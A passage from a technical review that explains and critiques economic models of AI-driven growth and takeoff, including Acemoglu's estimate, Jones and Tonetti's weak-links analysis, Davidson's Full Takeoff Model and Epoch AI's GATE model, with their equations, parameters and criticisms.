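where Q is total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace the people whose work AI also does, and N is the contribution of people who do supplementary work. Output is now linear in compute. When Q is large, doubling it almost doubles output, however scarce human labour is.

In this economy, no worker earns more than it would cost to replace them with compute. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as Q grows and H stays the same. But Restrepo shows that total wages don't fall below their level before AI. Otherwise a group of workers could do better by producing everything the old way in a zone without AI. The argument fails if the workers also need land or some other scarce resource that the AI economy is using.

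In Restrepo's model, output grows at the same rate as compute, or faster if AI also does science. If it does, and returns to research are a third, 25% annual growth in compute would produce about 33% annual growth in output. Growth doesn't explode, mainly because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate. In the models where growth does explode, higher output pays for more machines, which raise output further.

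### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses the same kind of task model but reaches a much smaller estimate. He estimates that AI will add between 1.1% and 1.6% to US GDP over ten years, according to *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, an MIT article on his research.

He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain in productivity from a small improvement is the share of the economy it affects multiplied by the average cost saving. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and it will be profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. On these tasks AI saves about 27% of labour costs, or roughly 14.4% of total costs. The result is

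4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

over the decade. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a reply to the 2024 draft, gives the annual gain as about 0.06%. GDP rises by more than productivity because higher productivity encourages investment.

The small number of tasks matters most. Even if AI were unlimited and free on tasks that make up 4.6% of costs, output would rise by only about 2% with σ at 0.3, or 7.5% with σ at 0.61, if workers stayed in their present jobs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings come from experiments with early language models in writing and customer service. Acemoglu also leaves out any acceleration of science. These choices are defensible for AI like the tools of 2023, but a system that could do most office work would change all the inputs at once.

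In a 2024 reply to Acemoglu, Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of his empirical choices and calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). That comes to about 7% over a decade, ten times Acemoglu's figure.

Acemoglu's result is consistent with models of explosive growth, because automating a small share of tasks has a small effect in those models too. The disagreement is about how many tasks AI will be able to do. Hulten's theorem doesn't determine that number, and it is accurate only for small changes.

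### Weak links and the pace of automation

Jones and Tonetti allow for very large changes but still expect growth to accelerate slowly. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits output, and they set σ at 0.3. If everyone stayed in their present job, unlimited AI for all the work now done by software, which is about 2% of GDP, would raise GDP by less than 1%. Unlimited AI for all cognitive labour, about a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth. If the displaced cognitive workers instead took physical jobs and were as productive as the people already in them, that gain would be nearly 50%.

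To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, the automated share in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would have been lost, because the economy couldn't have used fast-improving machines on new tasks. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. Halving the estimated rate of automation cuts the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

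In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if AI continues the past pattern of automation in private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% above its previous trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are automated. For example, deciding which matrix to invert is a weak link if a person still has to do it, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

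According to the limit formula, with plentiful capital, automating about 17% of the remaining human tasks each year produces 30% growth when σ is 0.3. When σ is 0.61, about 10% a year is enough. These rates are six to ten times the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate. Very capable AI could plausibly reach them, since automating half of the remaining tasks in five years would mean automating 13% of what remained each year. But no automation rate since 1950 has come close.

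Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. The pace of automation matters just as much. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 on the grounds that automation will come earlier than the two economists consider. Their fastest scenario bases its pace on the computer industry's past, so it can't show what would happen if AI learned most jobs within a decade.

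### Evidence on substitution

Economists have estimated the elasticity between capital and labour many times, and nearly always find a value below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 literature review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues that arrives at 0.3, and newer studies that estimate values between 0.4 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use a 2020 review by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued for a value above 1, but Trammell and Korinek think the evidence is against them.

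The history of computers also suggests a low value. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

These estimates are hard to apply to AI, partly because they measure the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, while σ in the limit formula is the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms also automate more tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than one task is for another. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as an upper bound on σ, and a lower σ would make the bottlenecks tighter.

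Past estimates also come from an economy where machines could do only some of the work. As the automated share approaches 100%, capital becomes a perfect substitute for labour even if σ between tasks stays at 0.3. A low past elasticity is evidence of how much the remaining human tasks will hold back output, but not of whether any will remain.

The estimates may not hold for very large changes either. The limit formula assumes that σ stays the same while AI's work on some tasks increases by many orders of magnitude, and no historical data cover such a change. Trammell and Korinek note that the elasticity between energy and other inputs is often well below 1 over short periods but much higher over long ones. If people can likewise reorganise production to need less of the work AI can't do, a σ estimated from past data would understate how far output could eventually rise.

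## Davidson's takeoff model joins compute to automation (2023)

Most of the economists' models need an outside estimate of when AI will be able to do the work. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, supplies one by putting a training requirement like Cotra's inside a growth model. In his Full Takeoff Model, AI that can do part of the world's work helps fund and carry out the research that leads to AI that can do all of it. The model's main results are the year when AI could do every cognitive task and the length of the "takeoff", the time between AI being able to do 20% of those tasks and all of them.

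A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI, and within a year if they made it a priority. To automate the task, they also need enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. About half of the world's $100 trillion annual output pays for labour, so AI that could automate 20% of tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

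### One turn of the loop

At each time step, the model multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and software (the gain from better algorithms since 2020) to get the effective compute in the largest training run. The size of the run determines the automated share, f. By default, AI can do 20% of tasks when a run reaches 10^32 effective FLOP, and all of them at 10^36. The *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's full account of the model, takes Cotra's median for transformative AI to be 10^35 and adds one order of magnitude, because doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy.

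The automated share then determines how much cognitive work, W, gets done. In simplified form,

W = [f · (C/f)^ρ + (1 − f) · (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is Trammell and Korinek's task equation with AI in place of capital. L is the number of human workers, and C is the number of people whose work AI could match with the available compute. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5, which makes σ about 0.67. Automating half of all tasks then doubles cognitive work if AI does as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining one, and multiplies it by up to eight if AI is unlimited.

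Production also needs buildings and machines, which neither people nor AI can replace. Again in simplified form,

output = A · [a · K^r + (1 − a) · W^r]^(1/r)

where K is physical capital, a is its weight, r is a second negative substitution parameter, and A is general technology, which improves at a fixed rate. If cognitive work became unlimited but capital didn't grow, output would level off. Davidson's "wild guess" is that it would level off at about six times its starting level for goods and services, and at about a hundred times for hardware research. Software research has a similar function, but with the chips available for experiments in place of machines.

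Each year's research adds to a running total, which determines how efficient hardware and software are (∝ means "is proportional to"):

FLOP per dollar ∝ (cumulative hardware research)^5

software ∝ (cumulative software research)^1.25

The exponents are the returns to research, which Davidson estimated from past spending and progress. For software, he followed Cotra in assuming that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, although most benchmark measurements gave a doubling time of one or two years. A faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

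Higher output and better chips make the next training run larger, which raises the automated share again.

| Assumption | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
| Effective FLOP gap, from 20% to 100% of tasks | 4 OOMs |
| Compute to run one AI worker | 10^16 FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms |
| ρ between cognitive tasks | −0.5 (σ about 0.67) |
| Returns to hardware research | 5 |
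| Returns to software research | 1.25 |
| Automated share at which investors "wake up" | 6% |
| World spending on AI compute after that | Doubles about every 3 years |
| Share of world compute in the largest run after that | Triples every year, up to a limit |
| Hardware research spending after that | Grows 17% a year |
| Software research spending after that | Grows 25% a year |

The "wake-up" is the point at which governments and investors recognise what AI could be worth. At that point the model switches to faster growth in spending, without explaining their decisions. The *Takeoff speeds report* bases its estimate of how fast chip production could expand on the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, which grew 14–29% a year; wartime munitions production, which mostly grew 20–45%; and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. Its central estimate is 22%.

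A developer can increase its training compute faster than this for a while by using more of the chips that already exist. In 2022, the largest training run could have grown by three or four orders of magnitude before it used a tenth of the world's computing power. Davidson expected this room for growth to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030.

### How far apart 20% and 100% are

The effective FLOP gap is the model's most distinctive assumption, and the evidence for it is weak. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The model's code adds about two more between 1% and 20% of tasks. (GATE has a similar parameter.)

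The largest training run at the time, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Davidson thought a system trained with 300 times as much compute still couldn't readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. With a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, that leaves a gap of at most nine orders of magnitude.

Differences between tasks suggest a wide gap. In Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of scores from OpenAI's GPT models, the first benchmark to pass 90% needed four or five orders of magnitude less training compute than the last. The *Takeoff speeds report* reduces this to three because training methods had since improved, then adds two because jobs vary more than language tests do. Some kinds of training also need far more compute than others. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned a video game largely by trial and error, had about as many parameters as the first GPT model but took roughly 10,000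 times as much compute to train.

Comparisons between brains suggest that the gap in training compute is narrow. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. If that relationship held over a much wider range of sizes, a brain ten times larger would add about 110 points, enough to go from doing very few jobs to nearly all of them. A model ten times larger needs about a hundred times as much training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude.

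Firms may also struggle to automate part of a job, because its tasks depend on one another and reorganising the work takes years. If so, AI that could readily do a fifth of all tasks might be only slightly less capable than AI that could do all of them.

Davidson's estimate of four orders of magnitude is roughly a weighted average of such estimates. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed review of his report, objects to averaging them. The gap runs from the easiest task for AI to the hardest, so evidence from a single skill, or a single scale of intelligence, can only give a minimum. A calculator, for example, multiplies large numbers better than any person but can do very little else. The reviewer would therefore give most weight to comparisons between different tasks. The objection is strong, particularly against the brain comparisons, and it implies a gap of more than four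 orders of magnitude.

### What the model predicts

Davidson first calculates how long takeoff would last if AI did none of the work. A developer crosses one of the four orders of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips. It crosses the other three at a rate of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which takes about eight years. The full model includes more obstacles and gives a takeoff of 12 years. Letting AI contribute to research and output shortens that to about five years, with full automation in 2044.

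The benefit of joining compute to automation is clearest in his comparison with Cotra's method at the same training requirements:

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

In the middle row, AI's own contribution accounts for about six years of the difference and faster growth in spending for about two, while other changes make the date slightly later. The comparison understates the effect because the anchors column gives the date of transformative AI, and full automation is harder to reach.

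Published dates from the model range from about 2040 to 2045, partly because some come from a single run and others are the median of many. The 2044 result uses the best guess for every parameter but doesn't let a developer compensate for a smaller training run by using more compute per task when running the trained AI. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer that could complete a training run of 10^36 FLOP in four months would also have enough compute to run about ten trillion AI workers, so it could use far more compute on each task. Allowing this trade-off brings the best-guess date forward by about five years, to around 2040.

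For the median, Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different values for each parameter. The training requirement came from Cotra's distribution, shifted up by one order of magnitude. The website's *Monte Carlo analysis* gives these results:

| Percentile | AI could do all cognitive tasks | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 0.8 |
| 20th | 2032 | 1.2 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2.9 |
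| 80th | 2070 | 7.6 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 |

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years, probably from a different set of runs.

The median takeoff is shorter than in the best-guess run partly because Davidson excluded combinations of values that implied AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of AI research tasks. Combining a low training requirement with a wide gap would imply this, so the exclusions reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Some runs also made AI research easier to automate than other work, which speeds up takeoff.

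The median year for 20% automation is 2038, five years before the median for 100%, but the median takeoff lasts only 2.9 years. These figures are consistent because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians. The takeoff figures also leave out runs that don't reach full automation by 2100.

All these dates describe what AI could do. The model assumes that firms adopt AI without delay, so Davidson warns that its growth rates for world output are probably too high. In an earlier post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that if people keep control of AI, its actual use would take about ten years to rise from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. His own median for takeoff in capabilities stayed at three years after he allowed for what the model omits, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take less than about four months and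 a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years.

### Which assumptions matter most

To find out which parameters matter most, Davidson changed each one from a conservative to an aggressive value and left the others alone. He ranked them by their effect on the speed of takeoff:

1. the training requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel (λ in the research equation)
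4. returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. σ between cognitive tasks in research
7. how far extra thinking time can replace training

The training requirement also strongly affects the date. In a second set of runs, with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. A low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. It also means the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so a developer can cross much of the gap just by buying more chips.

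The elasticity σ ranks sixth, and only for research. The σ that determines how much partial automation raises ordinary output, which was important in the economists' models, isn't on the list because of what the model measures. A low σ in the wider economy reduces the extra income from partial automation, and so the money available for chips, but it doesn't change the size of training run that AI needs to do a task. If takeoff meant the time for growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20% a year, σ would probably rank higher.

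The ranking is also approximate. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial", and the reviewer pointed out that one parameter's effect can depend on the values of the others. A comment on *review report of davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a critique by Trent Kannegieter, gives an example. With the parallel research parameter at 0.7 (ten times the research effort produces about five times the progress), the best-guess settings reach full automation in 2040 and the aggressive settings in 2027. Lowering the parameter to 0.1 has an even larger effect with conservative settings. A test that holds everything else at its best guess can't detect these interactions.

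### Counterintuitive results and other criticisms

With a fixed training requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but full automation arrive earlier. If AI needs 10^36 FLOP to do every task, a gap of four orders of magnitude means it can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, while a gap of two means it needs 10^34. AI therefore starts helping with research much sooner when the gap is wider. The reviewer advised Davidson to mention this wherever it came up, because an assumption that speeds up takeoff can also delay it.

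A stranger result comes from how the code sets the requirements for less than 20% of tasks. It stretches them in proportion to the gap above 20%. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, and keeps the requirement for 20% the same:

| Automated share | Default requirement (FLOP) | With the hardest tasks 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
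| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

The compute needed for the first 5% falls by a factor of about 12, although the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. Investors then wake up about two and a half years sooner. Changing the code to keep the lower requirements fixed restores the original wake-up time and lengthens takeoff from 8.6 years to 11.

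Davidson links the two ranges because he thinks that if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, those below it probably are too. This is reasonable if the gap is narrow because most tasks need similar abilities, but less convincing if the gap is wide for a reason that applies only to hard tasks, such as needing long training by trial and error.

The model also can't show that a slower takeoff generally brings full automation forward, because whatever widens the gap may affect other parameters too. If some tasks are hard to automate because they are closely tied to other work, σ in research is probably lower. With ρ at −1.25 instead of −0.5, automating half of research tasks speeds up research by at most 3.5 times instead of eight. With this lower ρ, a gap of seven orders of magnitude, and no option of extra thinking time, takeoff is slower and full automation comes later.

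Davidson's post also claims that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard to develop. He struggled to get a longer takeoff from the model with a training requirement below 10^38 FLOP. But the model has no term for data. If AI learned the easy tasks but a shortage of good training data delayed the rest, investors might lose interest, and takeoff could be slow even with a modest compute requirement.

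New kinds of work cause a similar problem. Davidson suggests lowering ρ and raising the training requirement to account for new tasks that AI can't do. The requirement would then depend on which tasks exist when AI becomes capable enough, so a forecaster would need some idea of that date before running the model.

The reviewer also objected to multiplying hardware by software, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The reviewer calculated that a fixed multiplier would understate that advantage by a factor of about 150 between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP. Three more advances of that kind would raise the error to a factor of several million, though most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested don't depend on scale.

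Critics disagreed about whether the model's forecast was too early or too late. The reviewer thought there was a good chance that some new technique would produce human-level AI within the decade, much sooner than the model predicts. Kannegieter gave five arguments for later dates, including the risk to chip supplies from Taiwan, and published them with Davidson's encouragement. The reviewer also proposed starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, but that would be a weak test because Davidson had used data from those years to set some of the parameters. A 2025 rerun with newer measurements of compute and algorithms better showed how much the forecast depended on its original inputs.

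## How Epoch AI's GATE model works (2025)

In Davidson's model, investors take notice once AI can do 6% of tasks, and spending then grows at rates he chose in advance. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), released in March 2025, replaces that rule with a single imaginary planner who runs the world economy and knows how much compute it will take to automate each task. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption and several kinds of investment, aiming to make people as well off as possible over the long run.

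GATE has three modules. In the compute module, investment pays for chips and research. The automation module uses the resulting compute to calculate what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers there are to do them. The production module calculates what those digital workers produce together with people and machines, and this output pays for the next year's investment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought it modeled how AI revenue leads to new chip factories better than earlier takeoff models did.

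### Compute: research, ceilings and chips

The planner can buy more chips, pay for research that improves chips, or pay for research that improves algorithms. Both kinds of research follow Charles Jones's equation, with a ceiling added:

growth rate of efficiency = θ · R^λ · E^(−β) · (log E_max − log E) / (log E_max − log E_0)

R is yearly spending on research, E is current efficiency, E_0 is efficiency at the start of 2025 and E_max is the maximum efficiency the technology can reach. Epoch AI sets θ so that efficiency initially grows by 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. The last factor starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as E approaches E_max. Software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as at the start of 2025, so each tenfold improvement lowers its factor by 0.25.

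Suppose software has become ten times as efficient, and the world now spends ten times as much on software research. With λ at 0.14, the extra spending multiplies the growth rate by 1.38. With β at 0.32, the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.48, and the ceiling multiplies it by 0.75. Software then improves by about 35% a year, half the initial rate.

The low λ is the product of two estimates. *Estimating Idea Production* found a λ of about 0.4 for human effort on the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. Epoch AI multiplied this by 0.35 because part of any increase in research spending goes to higher prices, such as salaries, so effort grows less than proportionally to spending.

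This adjustment makes the published settings ambiguous. Epoch AI lists returns to research (λ/β) as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. But dividing the λ for money (0.14) by β (0.32) gives only 0.44 for software, and the equivalent figure for hardware is 1.8. The listed returns fit the higher λ of 0.4, which is for research effort. If they applied to money, β for software would be 0.11, and growth in the example would be 56% a year instead of 35%. For software, the two readings fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold for accelerating growth.

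GATE assumes that hardware can reach at most 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, 100,000 times the 2025 level. To set this ceiling, Epoch AI estimated the energy limits of present chip technology, then assumed that electricity would become ten times cheaper and that a chip would last ten years. However, the calculation uses 4-bit arithmetic, while the 2025 level comes from an H100 chip doing 16-bit arithmetic, which takes more energy. At 16 bits, the ceiling would be about ten times lower.

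The software ceiling is much more speculative. A theoretical argument about image classifiers suggests that algorithms could improve by ten orders of magnitude, and a comparison with the compute a person uses while growing up suggests twelve. Epoch AI chose four, mainly because it thought algorithms would probably improve again by about as much as they had since 2014.

Better software makes every existing chip more useful, but better hardware affects only chips that developers have yet to buy. The yearly change in effective compute, C, is therefore

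change in C = C · (software growth) − 0.3 · C + (new chips, in effective FLOP)

The 0.3 is the depreciation rate, which Epoch AI based on the failure rate of processors in the Titan supercomputer. At the initial rates, software adds 70% and depreciation removes 30%, so effective compute would grow by 40% in a year even with no new chips. Ben Golub, an economist who also reviewed the model, considered this distinction between hardware and software critical and had not seen it in an economic model before.

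Buying chips quickly is expensive in GATE because the supply chain takes time to expand. If new chips in a year amount to a fraction x of the existing stock, their cost relative to the ordinary price is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

| New chips in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost relative to the ordinary price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

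The 2 in the formula is a timescale of two years, about as long as it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent of 4 is Epoch AI's judgement. Economists usually assume 2 for ordinary machinery, but Epoch AI thought the supply of AI chips was much less flexible. In the model, even replacing the 30% of chips that wear out each year costs more than twice the ordinary price.

In GATE, heat ultimately limits how much computing the world can do. Computing can use at most about 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off, which allows 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. Simulations start with about 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, so this limit matters only late in a simulation, if at all.

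### Training a larger model or running it for longer

The planner divides effective compute between training and inference. For simplicity, all training goes into one continuous run, and each year's training compute adds to the total. This simplification makes little difference while training budgets grow exponentially, because the most recent compute accounts for most of the total.

Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training. If C_T is the training compute and M is the largest useful increase in inference, then

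adjusted training compute = C_T · M^(1/m)

where m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that can replace one of training. For example, suppose the training run is 10^30 FLOP, M is 100 and m is 2. The adjusted figure is 10^30 × 100^(1/2), or 10^31 FLOP, so a hundred times more inference is worth ten times more training.

The default M is much larger, at 10^5. Four of the five orders of magnitude come from longer reasoning and similar techniques. The other comes from reversing "overtraining", in which developers train a small model for longer than usual to make it cheaper to run. With m at 2, the extra inference has the same effect as 316 times more training compute. Full automation requires 10^36.5 effective FLOP, but with this extra inference, a training run of 10^34 is enough.

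The planner can use AI on a task before the model has had enough training compute for it, but this takes extra inference compute each time. If a task needs ten times more training compute than the model has had, each digital worker on that task needs a hundred times more inference compute. This multiplier can reach at most 100,000. As training continues, the extra inference compute needed shrinks and eventually disappears.

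Golub asked Epoch AI to explain more clearly how GATE treats the cost of running large models, because developers usually charge more per word for their largest ones. A larger model could still be cheaper per task if it solved the problem more directly. GATE includes that benefit but leaves out the extra cost of running a large model on simple work, so it may somewhat overstate the value of training.

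### From compute to automated tasks

The automated share, f, depends on the adjusted training compute, C. It stays at 10% until C reaches a threshold, C_low. From there it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of C, until C reaches the training requirement, C_full, and AI can do everything:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 · (log C − log C_low) / (log C_full − log C_low)

GATE sets the threshold with a "FLOP gap fraction". The largest training run at the start of 2025 was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below the requirement of 10^36.5. Automation takes place over the last 55% of that distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude, so C_low is about 10^30.6. Each order of magnitude above it adds about 15 percentage points:

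| Adjusted training compute (FLOP) | Training run, with maximum help from inference (FLOP) | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 | 10% |
| 10^32 | 10^29.5 | 32% |
| 10^34 | 10^31.5 | 62% |
| 10^36.5 | 10^34 | 100% |

The evidence for the 55% is weak. Some studies predicted that AI would become able to automate a substantial amount of work over the next decade. Epoch AI expected training compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude in that time, so it put the threshold that far above the starting run. But this reasoning leaves out inference. When the model includes inference, automation can begin with a training run only 2.4 orders of magnitude above the starting one, which takes about five years at the same pace instead of ten.

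Even when AI can do a task, it needs enough compute to do much of it. A digital worker, which matches one person, needs from 10^15 FLOP of inference compute a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI based the lower figure on reading printed characters, one of the first jobs machines took over, and the higher one on the human brain, with an allowance for the brain's greater efficiency. An H100 performs 10^15 FLOP in one second, so over a year it could replace about 30 million people at the easiest task. Replacing one person at the hardest would take about 30 H100s running all year with 2025 software.

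Because of the inference penalty, when AI first becomes able to do the hardest task, each digital worker on it needs 100,000 times the minimum compute, or about three million H100s. The automated share in GATE can therefore reach 100% well before AI is cheap enough to replace people in every job. Better software reduces the number of chips needed, but the planner still has to weigh more training against the high cost of running a model that can barely do the work.

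The planner then spreads inference compute across the automated tasks. Because the tasks complement one another, it can't put all the compute into those that need the least. When people no longer work on the automated tasks, output is highest if the number of digital workers on each task is proportional to the compute needed per worker, raised to the power −σ. At the default σ of 0.61, a task that needs ten times more compute per worker gets a quarter as many workers, but two and a half times as much compute in total.

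### Production and the planner

GATE combines the work done on all tasks into effective labour, W:

W = [∫ (L_i + N_i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

L_i is the number of people working on task i, and N_i is the number of digital workers on it, which is zero if AI can't do the task. The integral adds up all the tasks, which are indexed from 0 to 1. By default, people who lose their work to AI move immediately to the remaining tasks.

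Effective labour then enters a Cobb-Douglas function, which is a CES function with an elasticity of exactly 1:

output = A · W^(1 − a − b) · K^a · F^b

K is physical capital, F is a fixed factor such as land, and A is the general level of technology. By default, a is 0.35 and b is 0, so F does not affect output. Doubling effective labour alone then raises output by 57%, and doubling both labour and capital doubles output. If b were 0.1, doubling both would raise output by only 87%.

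This makes physical capital much less of a bottleneck than in Davidson's model, where unlimited cognitive work with the same buildings and machines would raise output about sixfold. In GATE, a thousandfold increase in effective labour raises output almost ninetyfold, and there is no upper limit. Tasks that only humans can do still limit output. If AI were unlimited on half the tasks, effective labour could grow at most 5.8-fold and, with capital fixed, output at most 3.1-fold.

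The default ρ of −0.65 comes from the 2020 review by Knoblach and colleagues that Erdil and Besiroglu also used. Epoch AI converted the ends of the review's range for σ, 0.45 and 0.87, into values of ρ and took roughly the midpoint. Those estimates are for capital and labour, so, by Jones and Tonetti's argument, the ρ between tasks may well be lower.

Golub's main concern was that ρ stays the same throughout a simulation. AI might begin with routine work, making experienced professionals more productive, and later supervise or replace them. He thought many of the model's qualitative results could change if ρ varied over time or between parts of the economy. The objection applies to the other task models too, but it is especially important for one that follows the economy to full automation.

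The planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. It aims to maximise the total value of consumption over time, which is

∫ e^(−(d − n)t) · (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person, d is a discount rate of 5% a year and n is population growth of 0.25%. The parameter η, set at 1.45, describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. When a person's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth only 37% as much to them. The planner therefore has two reasons not to put everything into AI, since the benefits come later and go to people who will already be richer.

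Expanding ordinary capital quickly also costs extra, though less than expanding the supply of chips does. Epoch AI gives the example of a world that spends as much on new capital in one year as its existing capital is worth, and says around 70% of that spending is lost. Under the model's equation, 27% is lost and the other 73% becomes useful capital.

A computer searches for the best plan because no formula gives it directly. The planner makes five independent choices a year, and the program calculates 160 years of choices to produce an 80-year forecast, so it has 800 numbers to adjust. It starts with a guess and repeatedly changes the numbers in whatever direction increases the total value of consumption. The search can fail at some settings. When a result looks strange, Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the result changes a lot.

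Because the planner can foresee full automation, it starts investing before AI earns much. Epoch AI warns that spending and growth near the start of a simulation can therefore differ greatly from today's. In Davidson's model, investors respond to what AI can already do, which is probably closer to how companies behave.

### The default settings

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as forecasts conditional on the model's settings, not as its own predictions. In Epoch's experience, the training requirement, the FLOP gap fraction and the two returns to research affect the results most.

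| Parameter | Default | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36.5 effective FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's biological anchors |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra |
| FLOP gap fraction | 55% | 40% to 80% | Epoch AI's judgement |
| Automated share at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | Computing's share of world output |
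| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Knoblach and colleagues |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 | Davidson |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Maximum hardware efficiency | 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar | 10^21 to 10^25 | Energy limits of current chip technology |
| Maximum software efficiency | 10,000 times the 2025 level | 100 to 10^12 times | Past progress and rough theoretical arguments |
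| Compute to match a person at the easiest task | 10^15 FLOP a year | 10^13 to 10^17 | Character recognition |
| Extra compute for the hardest task | 9 OOMs | 7 to 11 OOMs | The human brain |

Epoch AI has published more than one value for some of these parameters. It has given the maximum software efficiency as both 10,000 and 100,000, the FLOP gap fraction as both 52% and 55%, and initial spending on software research as both $5 billion and $10 billion a year. The current documentation uses 10,000, 55% and $5 billion.

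The training requirement may have a larger problem. Cotra's estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, but GATE measures effective FLOP relative to 2025, and Epoch AI gives no conversion between the two. At GATE's default rate, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, so five years of progress would reduce the requirement by about 1.1 orders of magnitude, to 10^35.4. This difference is well within the range of eight orders of magnitude, but the default setting would still make automation come too late.

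### Three add-ons for a less ideal world

By default, GATE's planner has perfect foresight, captures every benefit of research and can move workers between jobs instantly. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain that Epoch AI created three add-ons because the default forecasts looked implausibly aggressive. Epoch AI left them off by default to avoid forcing a particular answer.

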